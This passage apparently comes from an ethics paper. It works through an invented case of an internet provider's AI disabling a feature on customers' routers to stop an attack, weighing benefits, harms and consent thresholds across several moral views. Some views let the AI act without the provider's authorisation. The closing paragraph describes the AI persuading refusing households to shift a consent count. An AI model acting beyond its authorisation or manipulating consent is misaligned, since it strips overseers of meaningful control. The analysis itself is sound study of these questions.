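An invented case shows where the views differ. An attack is spreading through a flaw in home routers, and an internet provider's AI system can stop it only by switching off a feature on every customer's router. The change is worth a net $40 to each household that accepts it and does an average of $4 of harm to each that refuses. Businesses outside the network will lose $2 million. Harm that the provider causes counts at five times its normal weight.

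In the formula derived earlier for dangerous protection, *b* is 40, *c* is 4, *H* is 2 million and *k* is 5. The share of households that must accept is

(*kc* + *kH*/*N*) / (*b* + *kc*)

With a million households, this is (20 + 10) / 60, or 50%. With ten million, it is (20 + 1) / 60, or 35%, because the loss to outside businesses is the same but more households share the benefit.

Suppose 45% of households accept the change. Among a million households, the benefits that count are $18 million and the weighted harms are $21 million, so the change is wrong. Among ten million, the benefits that count are $180 million and the weighted harms are $120 million, so it is justified. The other views give different results.

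| View or position | 1 million households | 10 million households |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Minimal | Permitted | Permitted |
| Harm-based | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Same standard as for humans | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Prior authorisation | Forbidden | Permitted if an accountable body approved it beforehand |
| Looser for small, reversible steps | Permitted only as a brief, low-risk step | Permitted |
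| Principals only | Forbidden unless the provider has authorised it | Forbidden unless the provider has authorised it |

The minimal view permits the change in both networks because it counts the benefit to every household, including those that refuse. Among a million households, the benefit totals $40 million, compared with a weighted loss of $10 million to outside businesses.

On the principals-only position, the AI system needs the provider's permission whatever the customers say. But the provider's managers then have to decide whether to give it, and on the harm-based view they should refuse when a million households are involved.

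Whether the change counts as a small step depends on how the average loss of $4 per household is distributed. Every household might lose the use of a camera for an afternoon, or one household in 1,000 might lose $4,000 when a business or medical device stops working. In the first case, the provider could reasonably switch the feature off for an hour while it asks people. In the second, a change to a million routers would cost about 1,000 households $4,000 each, and those households might not recover the money even if the provider switched the feature back on.

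The results also depend heavily on the estimate of *c*. The next table keeps the other figures the same.

| Harm to each refusing household | Share required, 1 million | Share required, 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 40% | 22% |
| $4 | 50% | 35% |
| $6 | 57% | 44% |
| $8 | 63% | 51% |

If 45% accept, the verdict for the larger network changes from permitted to forbidden once the true harm exceeds about $6.20. The verdict for the smaller network changes from forbidden to permitted if the harm is below about $2.90. An error in *c* would probably affect *b* too, because a more harmful change would also cause more trouble for the households that accept it. If the harm is really $8 and *b* falls to $36, the larger network needs 54% to accept.

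Such an error is easy to make when the harm is rare and severe. Suppose the provider tests the change on 1,000 routers, and one household in 1,000 would lose $4,000. There is a 37% chance that the test will find no losses. Even if the true rate were twice as high, which would make *c* $8, the chance would still be 14%. The provider would need to test tens of thousands of routers to tell the two rates apart reliably. Agreement among a million copies of its AI system that the change was safe could not replace that test.

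It might be easier for the AI system to change households' answers than to change the facts. To raise acceptance in the smaller network from 45% to 50%, it would have to persuade only one in 11 of the households that refused. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems persuaded nearly half of the people who were initially opposed. If the provider lets the same system estimate the harm, argue for the change and count the replies, its managers can learn very little from a result of 51% about whether they may go ahead.
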